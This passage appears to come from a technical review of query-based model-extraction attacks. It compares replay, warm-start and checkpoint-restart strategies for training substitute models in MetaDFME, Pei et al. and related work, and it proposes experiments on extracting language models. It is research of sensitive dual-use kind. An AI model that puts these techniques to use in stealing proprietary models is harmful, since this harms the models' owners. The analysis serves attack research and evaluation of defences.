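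The buffer in these experiments held one million pairs. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 the attacker made ten million queries, so by the end the buffer could hold at most a tenth of them. Replay in MetaDFME therefore had far less data to draw on by then than a warm start on the whole query set would.

### What the replay results show

The paper reports accuracy on the target's own test images after 1.2 million queries on MNIST, 2 million on SVHN and 10 million on each of the other two datasets.

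| Dataset | Target | DisGUIDE | MetaDFME |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.06% | 79.96% | 90.26% |
| SVHN | 96.48% | 95.40% | 95.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.55% | 81.82% | 85.24% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.28% | 50.21% | 56.42% |

MetaDFME's accuracy was also steadier than DisGUIDE's. During the second quarter of the CIFAR-10 attack, MetaDFME averaged 76.37% ± 0.46 points and DisGUIDE averaged 61.20% ± 2.01 points (95% confidence intervals).

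The paper doesn't report agreement, but the target's accuracy limits how far agreement can be from the substitute's accuracy. On MNIST that limit is 4.94 points, so MetaDFME's agreement was at least 85.32% and DisGUIDE's was at most 84.90%, which means MetaDFME made the closer copy. On the other three datasets the possible ranges overlap, and accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which substitute agreed with its target more often.

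DisGUIDE had a replay buffer of the same size, so none of this is evidence for replay. The paper attributes the improvement to the way MetaDFME trains its generator. If anything, DisGUIDE's swings in accuracy show that a buffer of a million old answers isn't enough to keep a substitute stable.

The ablations, experiments that remove or vary one part of a method, concern the generator too. On CIFAR-10, training the generator's copy for one, two or five steps gave final accuracies of 81.00%, 85.24% and 83.22%. Another experiment varied the generator's learning rates. No experiment removes replay, so the paper's claim that replay prevents forgetting rests on earlier research.

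### Replaying every answer

In *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing*, Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024) store every synthetic input with the target's label in a memory bank. After each new batch of queries, the substitute trains on the entire bank, starting from its existing weights. They say the bank is meant to prevent forgetting. In the terms used here, the attack is a warm start, and it shows that a data-free attack with a small query budget doesn't have to train the substitute only on recent data.

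They also augment the stored inputs without querying the target again, by flipping or rotating images and reusing the target's label. To avoid training the substitute on labels the target wouldn't give, they do this only when the two models agree on the original image. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they found that the target usually gave the altered copies of such images the same label. They don't alter images on which the models disagree, but give them more weight in training.

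The results use Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that subtracts what two models would achieve by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is ordinary agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, about 0.1 when there are ten equally common classes. After 30,000 queries on CIFAR-10, the substitute had an accuracy of 43.86% and a kappa of 39.45%, or about 45.5% agreement. After 5,000 queries on MNIST, accuracy was 80.24% and kappa was 78.03%, or roughly 80% agreement.

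Removing the flips and rotations lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 43.8% to 38.8% and kappa from 39.4% to 33.4%, so augmentation helped agreement as much as accuracy. Few studies measure the effect of augmentation in a warm-started extraction attack. Augmentation might help less if the substitute is closer to its target, or if the images are real photographs. Pei and colleagues also varied the generator's objectives, but they didn't remove the memory bank.

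### Why a replay ablation wouldn't test a restart

Suppose someone did run MetaDFME without its replay steps. Both versions would continue from the old weights, and only the data would differ:

$$\mathrm{Train}(\theta_{t-1},\, N_t) \quad\text{against}\quad \mathrm{Train}(\theta_{t-1},\, N_t \text{ and a sample of earlier pairs}).$$

If accuracy fell without replay, we would know that old answers are worth training on again, but not whether old weights are worth keeping. Restarting on the newest batch alone would be useless, and restarting on the whole query set causes no forgetting because the substitute trains on all the data at once.

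A direct test would be easier with Pei and colleagues' attack, which already saves all its queries in a bank. The attack sends 30,000 CIFAR-10 queries in batches of 256, which takes about 117 rounds. If the substitute makes one pass over the bank each round, it processes about 1.8 million examples in the whole attack. With the same amount of training, a researcher could train a new substitute from random weights for about 59 epochs on the finished bank. Comparing the two substitutes' agreement with the target would show whether keeping the old weights had reduced it.

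Restarting the substitute in every round would be a different and much harder experiment to run. One pass over the data is enough to update a trained substitute, but a newly initialized one would learn very little from one pass before it had to guide the generator. It would need many passes per round, so the comparison would no longer be at equal compute.

MetaDFME can't support even the final restart at its larger budgets, because the buffer no longer contains most of the answers. The attacker would have to save them separately, which requires planning more than storage space, since ten million small images take up about 30 gigabytes.

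### Pretrained substitutes

Restarting from a checkpoint is attractive only if the checkpoint is good, and recent extraction papers report that it often is. *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* generates 200,000 synthetic pictures from simple prompts such as "a photo of a [class name]" and pretrains the substitute on them before fine-tuning it on the target's outputs. Removing the pretraining lowered accuracy on every dataset.

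| Dataset | Queries | With pretraining | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 81.8% | 47.9% |
| ImageNet subset | not specified for this test | 69.7% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 150,000 | 60.5% | 43.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200,000 | 45.9% | 36.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the pretrained substitute was 80.6% accurate before its first query. Most of its final accuracy therefore came from the class names and the image generator, and the target's 5,000 answers seem to have added about a point. Another passage in the paper gives 87% accuracy for the same number of queries, which would make the gain about six points. On CIFAR-100, the answers raised accuracy more, from 45.5% to about 60%.

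The best checkpoint to return to may depend on whether the attacker wants an accurate classifier or transferable adversarial examples. The same paper saved the pretraining weights every five epochs and tested each version. Accuracy kept rising, but the success rate of adversarial examples rose only in the first few epochs and then gradually declined, so an earlier checkpoint might be better for producing transferable examples.

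In Oliynyk and colleagues' experiments, the apparent benefit of pretraining shrank as the number of queries grew. When the target was a pretrained ResNet-34, a ResNet-18 with ImageNet weights reached 82.68% agreement after 1,000 queries, while the unpretrained SimpleNet reached 48.16%. After 45,000 queries, the scores were 95.44% and 90.33%. The two substitutes have different architectures, so we can't attribute the whole difference to pretraining. The pattern still makes sense, since an attacker with few answers from the target has more to gain from pretraining.

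These findings concern only the first starting point. A warm start benefits from the pretrained weights $c$ as well, because its chain of training runs also began there. The relevant comparison in round $t$ is

$$\mathrm{Train}(c,\, D_t) \quad\text{against}\quad \mathrm{Train}(\theta_{t-1},\, D_t), \qquad\text{where } \theta_0 = \mathrm{Train}(c,\, D_0).$$

The choice depends on whether the training added to $c$ in earlier rounds helps or hurts. It could hurt if fine-tuning on a few seeds distorts general features that the pretrained network learned from a million photographs. Returning to $c$ would restore those features, while a warm start would have to relearn them. The diffusion-model paper can't test this because it uses all its queries in one batch. Oliynyk and colleagues train in rounds and start over each time, but the only reason they give for starting over is that previous work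 suggested it, and they report no alternative.

Outside model extraction, *Revisiting Warm-Start Training* and Omar and colleagues' text-classification experiments both suggest that the choice between restarting and fine-tuning makes little difference to a pretrained model's final score. Restarting from a pretrained checkpoint also tends to converge faster than training from random weights, so an attacker with a good checkpoint saves less training time by avoiding restarts.

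### Returning to the base model in self-training

Two well-known methods for training language models on their own output return to the base model in every iteration. In *STaR*, Zelikman and colleagues (2022) have a model write out its reasoning on a set of problems, fine-tune on the attempts that reach the correct answer, and use the improved model to write new attempts. They fine-tune the original pretrained model each time, instead of the latest one, and say they do this to avoid overfitting.

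Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) do the same in *Beyond Human Data*, which introduces ReST-EM for mathematics and programming problems. They want to limit overfitting to the task and drift from the base model. An earlier method, ReST, continued from the previous iteration's weights, so they compared the two approaches. Both performed similarly on the training task, but returning to the base model gave better results on related tasks that the model hadn't trained on.

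That comparison is closer to the attacker's decision than anything in the work on pretrained substitutes. It suggests a checkpoint restart might not raise agreement on inputs similar to the queries, but could raise it on inputs that differ from them, as they often do in ActiveThief.

The benefit may be smaller in extraction, however. In self-training, the model generates its own training examples, so a flaw learned in one iteration can reappear in the data for the next. The check on the final answer catches wrong results but can let poor reasoning through. In extraction, the labels come from the target, so they don't reproduce the substitute's mistakes. The substitute's flaws can still affect the data, but only by influencing which inputs the attacker sends.

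STaR and ReST-EM also accumulate data differently from model stealing. They generate a new set of solutions in each iteration and train on that set, which is closer to $\mathrm{Train}(c, N_t)$ in the notation used here. They can drop the old solutions because the new ones usually cover the same problems. An attacker who did this would lose answers for inputs that the new queries don't cover. A checkpoint restart should therefore choose its starting weights as these methods do but train on the whole query set.

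### Extraction of language models

Language-model substitutes nearly always begin from pretrained weights, so restarting one would almost certainly mean a checkpoint restart. No round-based attack on a language model from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare a checkpoint restart with continued training. Liu and colleagues' 2026 study of defences starts from the same pretrained model for each query budget, but each budget is a separate attack, and the substitutes trained on smaller budgets don't choose queries for those trained on larger ones. This design keeps the budgets comparable and wasn't meant to find the best way to update a substitute.

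Its three budgets would still make a convenient test. A researcher could nest them, so that the 1,000 queries include the first 100 and the 10,000 include the 1,000. One substitute would restart from the pretrained weights at each step, and another would continue training from the previous step's weights on all the answers so far. Testing both substitutes on prompts similar to the queries and on prompts from other tasks would show whether the pattern in ReST-EM also holds when the answers come from a target model.
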